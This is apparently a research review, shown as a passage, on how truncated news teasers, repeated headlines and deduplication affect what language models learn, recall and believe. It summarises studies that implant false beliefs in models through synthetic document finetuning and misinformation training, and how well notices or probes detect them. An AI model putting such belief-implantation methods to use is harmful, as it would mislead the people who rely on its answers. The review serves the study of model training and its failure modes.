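| Llama 3.1, 8B | 44.4% | 17.3% | 55.6% | 27.4% |
| Mistral, 7B | 67.6% | 23.9% | 74.1% | 30.5% |

Larger versions of Llama 2 did better throughout but still showed the drop. Mistral 7B matched a Llama model ten times its size, so size was not the only factor. In the test with moved sentences, noise reduced the drop for the largest Llama model to less than 2%. That model's remaining gap in the table, between 70.8% and 36.0%, is therefore probably mostly because later facts are harder.

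The form of the question also mattered. With invented lists of the languages that people speak, models could name the first language almost every time. Yes-or-no questions about the same lists were much harder, and accuracy was close to chance for the last language. Several questions that would expose a distorted belief about the hospital are yes-or-no questions, so a wrong answer would not prove that the qualification was missing from the training data.

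The effect was also much weaker in one of the 2024 tests, which used invented biographies with nine facts each. Ordinary training gave 98.4% accuracy on the first fact and 78.7% on the last. Every sentence in those biographies repeated the person's full name, which may have served as a cue that a question could also include. The film articles tended to use "it" after the first sentence. News articles do much the same, so a sentence like "the records were copies" could be hard for a model to recall when a question names the hospital.

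### Evidence from pretraining and newer models

All of these models had finished pretraining before the experiment began, and no one appears to have repeated the question test while training a model from scratch. In the closest study, *Positional Fragility in LLMs*, Xu, Solergibert i Llaquet and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on 83 billion tokens, about 2% of which came from books. They repeated some book passages up to 128 times, and each passage filled a whole sequence of 8,192 tokens.

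The start of a passage was a powerful cue for recall. After 128 exposures, the largest model reproduced 8,000 tokens perfectly from a 50-token opening for 248 of 500 passages. Recall fell sharply when the prompt began a little further into the passage, and a longer prompt only partly made up for it. At starting points 64 and 128 tokens in, the 8-billion-parameter model did slightly worse than the 3-billion one.

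This result supports the explanation that a model's access to a text depends on the text's opening, and extends it to pretraining. But Xu and colleagues measured word-for-word recall, and a model can know the facts in a passage without being able to reproduce it. In their experiment, each passage started at the beginning of a sequence, and recall fell when they placed passages deeper in the sequence. Most news articles are short enough to share a sequence with other documents, so their openings may be weaker cues.

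Small research groups can run pretraining experiments of this kind. *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026) trained pairs of models on the same data, with book excerpts repeated between 1 and 128 times, and changed only the order in which the models had to predict the text. Researchers could use a similar design to study facts that appear early and late in an article.

The opening of a text can also reduce what a model learns from the rest. For *New News*, Park, Zhang and Tanaka (2025) invented 75 plausible news items and trained Qwen2.5 models, an openly available family from 2024, on questions and answers about them. The models learned the news fairly well, but almost all of this learning disappeared when the researchers put the news item before each question and answer in the training text. Park and colleagues call this contextual shadowing. A model that has just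 read the news can already predict the answer, so its loss on the answer is low and it learns little from it.

The same should be true of paragraphs that repeat or follow from a headline. If the body of the hospital article mentions the deletion five more times, those mentions add little to what the model learned from the opening. A model may learn the main claim nearly as well from the 80-token teaser as from the full 800 tokens. Contextual shadowing wouldn't weaken what the model learns from paragraph six, because nothing in the opening makes a test database likely. The model would probably store that fact but could still fail to recall it when asked. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) likewise identifies recall as the bottleneck for facts held in a model's parameters.

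### How much harm truncation adds

The film results allow a rough estimate. Suppose a model recalls the hospital's main claim as often as a fact from a film article's first sentence, and paragraph six as often as a fact from the sixth sentence or later. Suppose also that recalling one does not affect the chance of recalling the other. The chance that a model trained on the full article knows the claim but not the qualification is then

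P(claim) × (1 − P(qualification)).

After the full article, the chance that the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 recalls the claim without its qualification is 0.409 × (1 − 0.107), or 37%. After a teaser, the chance is 41%, because the model can recall the claim equally often but never has the qualification. Truncation would make very little difference to this model. For the 70-billion-parameter version, the chances are 50% after the full article and 65% after the teaser. Adding noise in training changes these to 45% and 71%.

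Truncation therefore matters more for models that are better at recalling late facts. Current models are much stronger than Llama 2, and many reason in writing before they answer. Such a model might write down what it remembers of the hospital story and so prompt itself to recall paragraph six. A model trained only on the teaser could not do this, because it never saw paragraph six. If current models do retrieve facts this way, the estimates for Llama 2 understate the harm of teasers today, but nobody seems to have measured this.

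The number of exposures may matter more than length or position. A model is trained on most news pages far fewer than 100 times. *Knowledge Entropy Decay during Language Model Pretraining Hinders New Knowledge Acquisition* (2024) gave models new facts either once or in ten paraphrases. In models near the end of pretraining, facts that appeared once became less probable than they had been before, because further training erased what little the model had learned. A model trained on one copy of the full hospital article might retain neither the claim nor the qualification.

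A model is more likely to recall an event that many outlets report in their own words, but the extra reports may improve recall of the opening more than of the body. Saito and colleagues tested this in 2024 by having ChatGPT rewrite each film article in four ways. Also training on the rewrites raised accuracy on first sentences from 40.9% to 58.1%, but on the sixth and later sentences only from 10.7% to 13.2%. The researchers had asked ChatGPT to reorder the sentences, but the rewrites mostly kept the original order. Reporters who rewrite another newspaper's story also tend to keep the main claim first.

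## How readily does a model come to believe what its training documents assert?

Researchers have gotten models to recall, use and defend invented claims, usually by finetuning a model on thousands of documents about one claim. Models came to believe plausible claims even when every document opened with a notice that it was false. None of these experiments used teasers, which are scattered through pretraining data and are mostly true but incomplete, so only some of the results apply to them.

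### Using facts that the prompt does not mention

The first demonstrations of out-of-context learning, in 2023, used invented chatbots. In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) finetuned GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, on descriptions of seven chatbots. One of them, Pangolin, answers every question in German. The training data contained no examples of Pangolin's answers, so the model could learn this behavior only from the descriptions. The researchers then had the model answer English questions as Pangolin and checked whether it replied in German.

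Training on 300 copies of each description produced the right behaviour in at most 6% of tests, compared with 2% before training, and the researchers attributed the difference to noise. With 300 paraphrases instead of copies, accuracy rose to 17%. The models recalled descriptions more reliably than they acted on them. They did worst when they had to combine two documents, one naming a company called Latent as Pangolin's maker and one describing Pangolin. The best model scored 9% when the prompt mentioned only the maker.

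*Connecting the Dots* (2024) tested whether models could combine many more documents. The researchers finetuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on about 5,000 statements of the distance or direction between "City 50337" and known cities at least 2,000 km away. No single statement identified the city, but when asked which country it was in or what people ate there, the model gave answers that fitted Paris more often than a baseline did. It did much worse when, instead of finetuning it, the researchers put up to 200 of the statements in the prompt and did not let it reason in writing. GPT-4 outperformed GPT-3.5, but the ability was unreliable, especially when smaller models had to learn complicated patterns.

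*Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) mentions another example, in which models finetuned only on risky choices described themselves as risky. According to *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025), models' accuracy at drawing conclusions from training documents rises steadily with the logarithm of the number of parameters, but models still do poorly when they must combine several facts.

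A model that has read only the hospital teaser would need to combine several facts from other pages to work out that the agent had access only to a test database. The false conclusion that patients lost data is probably easier to reach, because it requires only the teaser and general knowledge of hospitals.

### Implanting a claim with synthetic documents

Synthetic document finetuning deliberately uses out-of-context learning to make a model believe a chosen claim. Slocum and colleagues began with a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the claim is true. From this, a language model generated types of document that might exist in that world, such as news articles and textbooks, then ideas for each type. It then wrote and revised 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each. The researchers added 40,000 ordinary web pages and finetuned Llama 3.3 70B, a Meta model from 2024,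 to predict the text of both. They also put a short tag before each synthetic document and excluded it from the loss. Without the tag and the web pages, the model tended to mention the claim in unrelated conversations.

One of the 24 false claims was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F, when the normal temperature is 350°F. The researchers asked the model about this directly, and also had it write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for bakery kitchens and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. They also told it that it had just been finetuned on something false and should answer from common sense. The model generally kept the more plausible claims in all of these tests. Letting a reasoning model think for longer made hardly any difference, and one noted that 350°F was common advice but still settled on 450°F.

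The researchers then trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to separate implanted false claims from true ones. In the strictest version of this test, run on a smaller Llama model, the result depended on how plausible the claim was.

| Kind of false claim | Example | Did the probe detect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | In no case |
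| Event before the cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV tour in 2022 | In two of five cases |
| Subtle technical falsehood | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane from the air | Generally yes |
| Egregious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Generally yes |

A model may still believe a claim that a probe detects, because the probe could be picking up quirks of the synthetic text. But belief in the egregious claims was also weaker in the behavioural tests. A model that used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems could still identify the law as false when asked to criticise a text about it. On most measures, the probability that the original model gave to a false answer accounted for about 60% of the variation in later belief. The claim that an AI agent deleted records at a regional hospital describes a plausible recent event, so it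 resembles the claims that were easiest to implant.

Models usually came to believe a claim after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens, and more documents helped with egregious claims. When the researchers kept 40,000 documents but generated them from fewer prompts, the model's answers to direct questions barely changed, but it used the claim much less in estimates and in reasoning about causes. Clear statements of the claim and agreement between documents also helped, while realism mattered little.

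Teasers meet some of these conditions. Each teaser about the hospital states the main claim plainly, and most agree. But they all describe the deletion in much the same way and rarely discuss its consequences. A model might therefore learn to answer questions about the deletion without using that information much in other contexts.

Explicit warnings had surprisingly little effect. Slocum and colleagues put a notice at the top of every document stating that it was synthetic and was meant to make models believe something false. In another version, they added a summary of exactly which parts were false. Belief fell for the egregious claims but hardly at all for the more plausible ones. The model could interpret the notices, since it pointed to them and identified the contents as false when the researchers asked whether the documents were trustworthy.

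A notice that the claims were false did work when the researchers trained the model on conversations instead of documents and also told it to act as if the claims were true. After training they removed this instruction, and the model did not believe any of the claims, plausible or egregious. The same instruction at the top of a document fully prevented belief only in the egregious claims. The researchers suggest that the model learned the claims as part of a role, which it dropped once the instruction was gone.

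News pages contain no such instruction. The hospital teaser has a subscription notice and the phrase "according to an internal memo". Both are far weaker than a statement that the article is false, so they would probably do little to make a model cautious about the claim. However, the notices in the experiments were separate from the claim, and a hedge in the same sentence as the claim might work better.

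Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to train an 8-billion-parameter model to believe any fact placed in a special tag in its prompt. They finetuned it on documents about thousands of false facts, putting the relevant fact in the tag before each document. On simple questions about new facts, the share of answers that followed the tagged fact without mentioning the tag rose from 9% to 86%. But when a user questioned an answer and then cited authoritative sources against it, this model gave up its claims more often than models finetuned on 10,000 documents about one claim.

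Sutradhar and Roger also measured how strongly words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared in the models' internal activations. In a model finetuned on one false fact, these words appeared when it processed other false facts but not the one it was trained on. This agrees with the earlier probe results, although the newer method relies on a list of words and could miss doubt that those words don't capture.

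### Why a quiz can misjudge a belief

A model can give a false answer nearly every time someone asks directly and still rarely act on it. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) finetuned eight models on 1,000 false statements per country, such as that the capital of France is Berlin. After a short opening phrase, the models gave the false capital a higher probability than the true one in 95.8% to 100% of cases.

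They then had each model play a guessing game. A board shows eight city cards, including the true capital and the false one. A program asks the model seven yes-or-no questions, each about whether the capital is one of four named cities, and picks the card that best fits the answers. Because the program's rule never changes, any change in its picks must come from the model. With models finetuned on the false statements, the program picked the false capital in 2.7% to 21.3% of games. It sometimes made the same mistake with models finetuned on true statements, so the false statements accounted for an increase of only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points.

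The design of the game explains part of this gap. Only four of the seven questions separate the true capital from the false one, and the false card normally wins only if the model answers at least three of those four in its favour. A model that independently gave the false answer to each separating question 30% of the time would reach three or more false answers only about 8% of the time. But the smallest model was also inconsistent on single questions, favouring the false capital on 42.4% of them, compared with 27% to 29% for models trained on true statements.

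The training data probably explains some of the rest. The false statements came from templates and contradicted facts the models had learned well. Slocum and colleagues found that this kind of repetition is better at teaching a model to answer direct questions about a claim than to use the claim. The direct test also resembled the training sentences, so a model could pass by completing a familiar phrase.

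A correct answer can also be misleading, because false statements can shift a model's preferences without changing its direct answer. After 500 false statements per country, the smallest model still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases, yet those cases produced 26 of the 63 games in which the pick changed from the true capital to the false one. False training also caused errors with no obvious link to the false capital. The program's accuracy with Gemma 2, a Google model from 2024, fell by 26.4 points, and picks of the false capital accounted for only 10.3 of those points.

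Asking a model how many records the hospital's agent deleted would therefore be a poor test of belief unless it were paired with a task such as the clinic's risk assessment. That task would also need a comparison model that had never read the teaser, since any model might warn a clinic about deleted files.

Tian and Rizoiu also used real posts, which are closer to teasers. During Australia's bushfires in January 2020, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. Police had taken legal action against 183 people and charged 24 of them with deliberately lighting fires. The researchers trained a Qwen3.5 model, from 2026, on 100 passages from the posts, which made up 1.76% of the training text. They then asked it for summaries, opinions and briefings about the fires.

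The model mentioned arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 3 of 36 after training on corrected posts and 1 of 36 after neutral text. Ten of the 12 prompts did not mention arson, and they produced 13 of the 15 false answers. Only seven of the 15 gave the number of arrests as 183, while others gave it as 133, 18 or 13.

The researchers varied the number and the wording separately to find out which part of the posts led to belief in the false story. Passages about "arrests for arson" led to claims of arson arrests in 58% of answers, even when the passages gave the correct number, 24. Passages that gave 183 but described the charges accurately never led to such claims. Checking only the number would have missed most of the damage. Similarly, a model could learn the corrected figure for the hospital's agent, 4,000 deleted records, and still believe that patients lost their files.

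Later training on the truth did not always repair the damage. In one version of the capitals experiment, false statements replaced the true ones. After correction, the models chose the true capital in at least 96.4% of direct comparisons, but the program's accuracy was only 10.8%, below the 12.5% expected by chance. After the same correction, accuracy was 88.4% for models never trained on the false statements, and 82.7% when the false statements had appeared alongside true ones, as they would in a web corpus. The severe damage may therefore be uncommon outside the laboratory, and it appeared clearly in only one model.

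### When documents disagree

A teaser usually doesn't contradict the full article. "An AI agent deleted patient records" is compatible with "the records were copies", so a model can learn both. The clearest conflict in the hospital story is between the original figure of 40,000 and the corrected figure of 4,000.

Frequency has a direct effect on such a conflict. Suppose a share f of the pages give 40,000, the rest give 4,000, and nothing in the preceding text tells them apart. If p is the probability the model gives to 40,000, its average loss on the number is

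−f log p − (1 − f) log(1 − p),

which is lowest when p = f. If three quarters of the pages have the old number, the loss favours a model that gives it a probability of 75%.

True answers may have some advantage beyond their frequency. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) trained models from scratch on mathematics problems with correct and incorrect solutions in equal numbers. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters scored 59.0% on a measure of preference for correct answers, while models with 26 million or fewer did no better than chance. The paper also shows how researchers can overestimate this advantage. If N different errors share half of the data equally, each has a probability of 0.5/N, so the correct answer is more probable than any one of them even in a model that only reproduces frequencies. News errors are less varied. If every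 teaser repeats the same wrong figure of 40,000, N is 1 and the correct number has no such advantage.

When training documents conflict, their style can affect which one a model believes. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) invented 1,000 people and gave each two conflicting sets of facts, written in different styles. They finetuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on equal numbers of both and counted how often it gave each version the higher probability, where 50% means no preference. It favoured newspaper style over social media in 60.7% of tests and over novels in 63.9%, but had no real preference between newspapers and scientific reports. In another family of models, the preference for newspapers over social media grew with model size.

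Li and colleagues proposed that models learn which features are typical of documents that agree with each other. To test this, they attributed conflicting facts to two groups of made-up newspapers and added texts that supported one group more often. The model then favoured that group's version even for people the added texts did not cover. When the added texts supported both groups equally, it had almost no preference. Teasers and full articles share a style, so style would not help a model choose between them. But style might lead a model to favour a newspaper's old figure over a correction that appeared only on social media.

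Models can also learn to trust named sources. In a second experiment, Berglund and colleagues attributed conflicting descriptions of 60 chatbots to two invented outlets, TechNews and BusinessNews. Other text confirmed one of the two descriptions for 40 of the chatbots. When TechNews was right 75% of the time, GPT-3 gave TechNews's description of the remaining chatbots in 92% of tests. The experiment tested whether the model could recall the description, not whether it could act on it.

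Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, found a related effect on what models learn later. They gave famous people random aliases and trained a model on definitions that linked the two. Definitions with one tag always agreed with other training text about the alias, and those with a second tag never did. They then trained the model only on new definitions, and it learned more from those with the reliable tag, although nothing in that round showed which tag was reliable. The difference was small but significant, and increased with model size. In one test, though, the model learned even more from definitions with a new tag, a result the researchers couldn't explain.

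In 2025, Slocum and colleagues found that models were much less sensitive to sources. When they rewrote their synthetic documents to name famous institutions, invented ones or none, the model's belief stayed about the same. Their documents all supported the same claim, so the model may have had no reason to weigh one source against another. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) found that models consistently prefer more reputable sources when the prompt contains contradictory claims. But a model that judges sources well in a prompt might not have done so during training.

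In pretraining, a model often doesn't see where a page came from. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, put each page's domain name before its text for the first 90% of training, then left it out so that the model would also work without it. A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained this way on 160 billion tokens performed as well as one trained normally on 240 billion. The model also answered 60.9% of commonsense questions correctly when each question came after the address of Fact Monster, a trivia site, compared with 53.6% when it came after the address of 4chan, a message board known for offensive posts.

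Some labels are less useful. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) found that web addresses sped up pretraining but quality scores and topic labels did not. *Beyond URLs* (2025) later found that finer-grained quality scores did speed it up. All three studies measured general performance, not which of two conflicting claims a model believes.

A domain name would not distinguish a newspaper's teasers from its full articles, but developers could label truncated pages using the classifiers that already detect missing content. Such a label would be coarse, so it might not speed up training, but it could still teach a model that the facts on these pages often need qualifying. The notices in the synthetic documents failed, which is a reason to doubt this. But Krasheninnikov and colleagues' tags worked because other documents confirmed or contradicted what followed them, and a corpus that contains some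 of the full articles would provide the same kind of evidence.

### From thousands of documents to a few teasers

These experiments differ from ordinary pretraining most in the amount of text. Ten hospital teasers and one full article come to 1,600 tokens. Implanted beliefs began to appear at 1 million tokens, which would take 12,500 teasers of 80 tokens each. Less text may be enough in pretraining, since many of the implanted claims had to replace something the model already believed, whereas a model would have no earlier belief about this hospital. Major incidents can also receive thousands of reports.

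Concentrated finetuning also makes a claim unusually prominent. Slocum and colleagues describe a model that held a false belief about a drug for the nerve disease ALS and mentioned the drug when asked about careers in healthcare policy. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found signs of the training subject in models' activations even when the models were processing random web text. Mixing in ordinary pretraining data mostly removed these signs, though the models sometimes learned the intended claim less well. Sutradhar and Roger found that models finetuned on one false fact also became worse at telling real things from invented ones. A claim from scattered teasers would be much less prominent, so the synthetic-document results probably overstate how often a model would act on it.

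Teasers also leave more for the model to infer. The synthetic documents stated the false claim and often its consequences, and the Facebook posts mentioned arson arrests. With the hospital teaser, the model would have to infer that patients lost their files.

That conclusion sounds likely, while the truth about the test database is surprising. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) examined a similar contrast by putting obviously true and false claims in the prompt as examples, then testing models on common misconceptions and surprising truths, such as that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year. Models did not steadily get better at this during pretraining. At some points they followed what was true, and at others what merely sounded true.

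## What happens when the same headline appears thousands of times?

Repetition makes a claim easier for a model to recall, and deduplication only partly offsets this. It removes identical pages well but leaves most reworded headlines in the corpus. It also removes repeated full articles more reliably than repeated teasers, because a few words of site-specific text make up a much larger share of a short page. For a widely reported event, teasers could therefore make up a larger share of the coverage after deduplication than before.

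### Where the copies come from

Many news stories begin as wire copy from agencies such as the Associated Press and Reuters. *Counting Protests in News Articles* (2021) notes that many local outlets publish agency articles in full or with few changes. The practice is much older than the web. *Noise-Robust De-Duplication at Scale* (Silcock, D'Amico-Wong and colleagues, 2022) studied 973 American newspapers from 1920 to 1977, when reprinted material filled over half of the local papers. Local editors shortened the agencies' stories to fit the page and wrote their own headlines. Editors usually shorten an inverted-pyramid story by cutting from the end, where the qualifications tend to be.

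Aggregators republish stories with small edits. News sites also list recent headlines in a "related stories" box beside each article. If a crawler collects 500 pages from one newspaper's site while the hospital story is in that box, and text extraction fails to remove the box, the corpus could gain 500 copies of the headline.

Crawlers also add copies when they revisit a page months later. Hugging Face, the company behind the FineWeb corpus, says a crawler can even store one page several times in a single crawl because different links lead to it. Some text repeats far more often than any news story. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, found a 61-word sentence about wedding design 61,036 times in C4, a web corpus from 2019.

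### What repetition does to recall

Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, continued pretraining a partly trained 7-billion-parameter model on ordinary text mixed with invented passages, such as one describing the fortieth government of Mars. In two versions of the experiment, they inserted each passage ten times, once every 100 training steps, with the wording either identical or changed each time. In a third, they inserted each passage only once.

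Every reading made the facts in a passage more probable, and the gain then faded until the next reading. The share of the gain that the model lost between steps t₁ and t₂ after the last reading was roughly

a · log(t₂/t₁),

where a larger a means faster forgetting. Identical copies produced bigger gains, but the model usually forgot them faster. When the researchers tested reworded sentences early in pretraining, a was 0.24 after identical copies and 0.20 after varied ones. Late in pretraining it was 0.21 for both. By the end of the experiment, identical and varied copies had left the model with about the same knowledge.

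Chang and colleagues infer that a model never learns a fact if the gaps between readings are long enough for each gain to disappear. They estimated the threshold gap by extending the forgetting curves, so its exact length is uncertain. If the inference holds, teasers and headline boxes could also distort a model's beliefs by repeating the claim about the hospital's deleted records often enough for the model to learn it, while the test database, which appears only in full articles, comes up too rarely. The model would then know the claim but not the qualification, even though the corpus contains both.

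Copies can reinforce each other even when they differ slightly. In *Mosaic Memory*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) inserted 100-token passages into books, ten times each, and finetuned a model on the books. They then measured how well the model's loss distinguished these passages from similar ones it had never read, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score was 0.90 for identical copies, 0.87 for copies with four tokens replaced, and 0.68 for copies with 32 replaced, compared with 0.59 for a passage that appeared only once.

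This experiment measured memory for particular strings, which does not amount to belief. *FictionalQA* (2025) reviews many studies in which repetition increased this kind of memorisation, and adds that too much repetition can make a model worse overall.

### Why varied wording can help

The experiments with film articles showed that a model can memorise a text and still fail to answer questions about it. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, found that varied wording largely prevents this. They trained small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with six facts. They then finetuned the models on questions and answers about half the people and tested them on questions about the other half.

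| Biographies of each person | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| One | 9.7% |
| Five in different words | 41% |
| One wording, with the sentences in five different orders | 70% |
| Five in different words, with the sentences shuffled | 96.6% |

Repeating the single biography did not solve the problem. Even a larger model trained on each biography 1,350 times could not answer most of the questions. To find out why, the researchers trained a simple classifier to predict a person's employer from the model's activations as it read a biography. When the model had been trained on one biography per person, the classifier failed until just before the employer's name, but with five varied biographies it succeeded as soon as the model had read the person's name. Without variety, the model had linked the employer to the sentences that came before it instead of to the person.

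Identical headlines may be less of a problem than identical biographies, partly because a headline puts the claim next to its subject. In the single biographies, the birth date always came right after the person's name, and the model answered 33% of questions about it correctly. Answers also improved for people with only one biography when other people had varied ones. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed questions about half of the people into pretraining, accuracy on the other half reached 86.6%, even with one biography each. The web contains plenty of varied text and answered questions, so 9.7% is probably far too low an estimate for a model trained on it.

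*Facts in Stats* (2025) reviews later work that also found models recall facts better after seeing them in several wordings, which seems to contradict Chang and colleagues. In *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?*, Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026) suggest that batch size, the amount of text a model processes before each update, may explain the difference. Rewording helped in their experiments, but less with larger batches, and Chang and colleagues had used the large batches typical of pretraining.

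Rewriting a text as a different kind of document helped more than paraphrasing it. Lee, Huang and colleagues took 36 recent research papers, court opinions and medical case reports, and compared training on the originals, on the originals with nine paraphrases of each, and on blog posts, textbook chapters and question-and-answer pages about the same material. The total amount of text about each subject was the same. In the test closest to real pretraining, a 7-billion-parameter model answered these shares of multiple-choice questions correctly.

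| Training text | Stated facts | Conclusions from several facts |
|---|---|---|
| None of these documents | 34.3% | 41.3% |
| Originals, repeated | 37.2% | 42.1% |
| Originals and paraphrases | 37.5% | 41.7% |
| Other kinds of document | 42.3% | 50.9% |

Other kinds of document had a larger advantage with larger models, and a 1-billion-parameter model gained little from them. Models trained on them were also worse at completing sentences close to the original text than models trained on the originals.

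These results suggest that a model may learn a headline's claim better from many outlets' reworded versions than from the same number of exact copies, although no one has tested this with headlines. Rewording alone might add little at the batch sizes developers use. Discussion of the headline would probably have a larger effect. Bloggers, columnists and forum users who read only the hospital teaser would write several kinds of document about lost patient records, none of which would mention the test database.

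Researchers now imitate this scattered coverage to teach models invented facts. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) generated 200 to 300 short documents about each invented subject in each language, including news items, advertisements and forum replies. The documents averaged about 20 tokens, not much longer than a headline.

Variety also affects how deeply a model believes a claim. Slocum and colleagues' least varied documents, all paraphrases of one description, produced shallower beliefs. A thousand versions of the hospital headline might also produce a shallower belief.

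*Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (2026) found that documents with the same meaning change a model's parameters in increasingly similar ways as the model becomes more capable. A thousand reworded headlines could therefore affect a capable model much like a thousand copies, but most deduplication software would treat them as different documents.

### How deduplication works

The simplest method of removing duplicates computes a hash of each document, a number that depends on its whole text, and keeps one document for each hash. Changing a single character changes the hash, so this method removes only identical documents.

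Lee, Ippolito and colleagues showed in 2021 that this was not enough, and introduced two methods that developers still use in some form. The first sorts every position in the corpus by the text that follows it, in a list called a suffix array, which puts repeated passages next to each other. The software then deletes all but one copy of any repeated passage of 50 or more tokens. The second, MinHash, looks for whole documents that are nearly the same.

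News was especially repetitive. In RealNews, a collection of 31 million articles, 13.6% were near-duplicates, compared with 3.0% of the pages in C4. Many were the same article on several sites with slightly different formatting. In another dataset drawn from news sites, two copies of a text differed only in that one began with the name of a town and the other with "(AP)". Deduplication made models produce memorised text about ten times less often. Later, *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) found that this benefit held for text repeated up to about 100 times but disappeared for text repeated more often. Deduplication may therefore help least with the most widespread headlines.

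Passage removal could also damage the hospital article. Its headline and opening have about 80 tokens, enough to count as a repeated passage. If the software deleted them from the full article and kept them on a teaser page, the article would still mention the test database but might not make clear which incident it was about. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues warned that a model could similarly learn a text without its attribution. The seven-word headline in a "related stories" box would be too short for the 50-token rule to remove.

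The original deduplication of RealNews was cruder. It compared only the first 100 characters of each document and dropped any document whose opening had already appeared. The hospital teaser and the full article begin with the same 100 characters, so this rule would keep whichever came first. If the teaser came first, the corpus would lose the qualification.

Developers now combine several methods of removing duplicates. *Olmo 3* (2025) removed exact copies, then near-duplicates, then repeated passages, and ended with 9.7 billion documents. *Essential-Web v1.0* started with 248.4 billion pages from 101 crawls and reports what each step removed as a percentage of the pages left by the step before.

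| Step | Pages removed | Pages left |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copies within a crawl | 32.1% | 168.7 billion |
| Exact copies across crawls | 45.6% | 91.7 billion |
| Near-duplicates within a crawl | 23.1% | 70.5 billion |

Together, these steps removed almost 72% of the pages. The second step removed the most because crawlers keep returning to pages that haven't changed. Even so, *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) points out that heavily deduplicated corpora still contain near-duplicates, paraphrased templates and pages that repeat the same information.

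### The hospital teaser under MinHash

MinHash estimates how much two pages overlap without comparing them word by word. *FineWeb2* (2025) splits each page into overlapping sequences of five words for this estimate. The similarity s of two pages is then the number of distinct sequences they share, divided by the number of distinct sequences on the two pages together.

A hash function assigns each sequence an effectively random number, and the software records the smallest number on each page. Two pages have the same smallest number with probability s. Essential-Web repeats this with 126 hash functions, arranged in 14 bands of 9, and counts two pages as duplicates if all nine numbers agree in at least one band. All nine agree in a given band with probability s⁹, so the chance of a match is

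1 − (1 − s⁹)¹⁴.

The hospital teaser page has 80 words, including a 20-word subscription notice, and contains 76 five-word sequences. Of these sequences, 56 lie entirely within the headline and opening. The full article has 600 words and 596 sequences. The corrected versions in the table change 40,000 to 4,000 in the headline and the lead, which alters ten sequences.

| Pair of pages | Sequences shared, out of all different sequences | Similarity | Chance of a match |
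|---|---|---|---|
| Teaser page and full article | 56 of 616 | 0.09 | Under 1 in 100 million |
| Teaser pages with different 20-word notices | 56 of 96 | 0.58 | 10% |
| First-day and corrected teaser pages with the same notice | 66 of 86 | 0.77 | 74% |
| Full articles with different 20-word notices | 596 of 636 | 0.94 | Over 99.9% |
| First-day and corrected full articles | 586 of 606 | 0.97 | Over 99.9% |

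A teaser almost never matches its full article, so deduplication rarely deletes one because of the other. Two copies of a teaser page with different notices match only about 10% of the time, so most of these copies survive. The notices have almost no effect on whether copies of a full article match, because a 20-word notice makes up a quarter of the teaser page but only about 3% of the full article page.

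When there are many copies, a page has more chances to match another, but some pages never will. A teaser page can match another only in a band where all nine of its smallest numbers come from the shared text. Each number does so with probability 56/76, so the chance that a page has no such band is

(1 − (56/76)⁹)¹⁴ ≈ 40%.

Suppose 100 outlets publish the hospital story in full and another 100 show only the teaser, each with its own notice. If the software keeps one page from each group of matching pages, about one full article and 40 teasers will remain. The share of pages that mention the test database falls from half to one in 41.

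This is an extreme case. Many sites use the same notice, which makes their teaser pages identical, and a quality filter might later remove some of the remaining pages for being too short. The result also varies with the settings. FineWeb uses bands of 8, which raises the chance of a match between two teaser pages with different notices to 17%. With the stricter settings that Lee, Ippolito and colleagues used in 2021, the chance would be about 1%.

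Reworded or shortened copies are harder still to match. In the old newspapers that Silcock and colleagues studied, two copies of the same story had an average similarity of only 0.23. At that similarity, Essential-Web's settings would match about one pair in 40,000. Scanning errors caused some of the differences between these copies, so web copies should be more alike.

Silcock and colleagues also searched about 13 million RealNews articles with a neural network trained to recognise copies. It placed about 902,000 articles in groups of duplicates, while a strict form of hashing placed only 82,000. When the researchers checked 50 of the groups that only the network had found, 20% were wrong, and many of those errors were updated versions of earlier stories. A network like this could remove many more repeated teasers than strict hashing, but it might also treat a corrected article as a copy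 of the original.

### Which version survives

Deduplication could improve a model's belief about the hospital by removing repeated teasers, or by removing old pages that give the figure as 40,000 and keeping only the corrected page. But if the software keeps an early page instead, the correction disappears from the corpus.

The outcome depends on how the software chooses between matching pages. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a pipeline that ranks matching documents by source priority, document quality and tie-breaking rules, then removes the lower-ranked one. Its developers designed it for speed and accepted some false matches. Ranking by source and quality would not necessarily favour the later version of the hospital article, since both versions come from the same newspaper and are equally well written.

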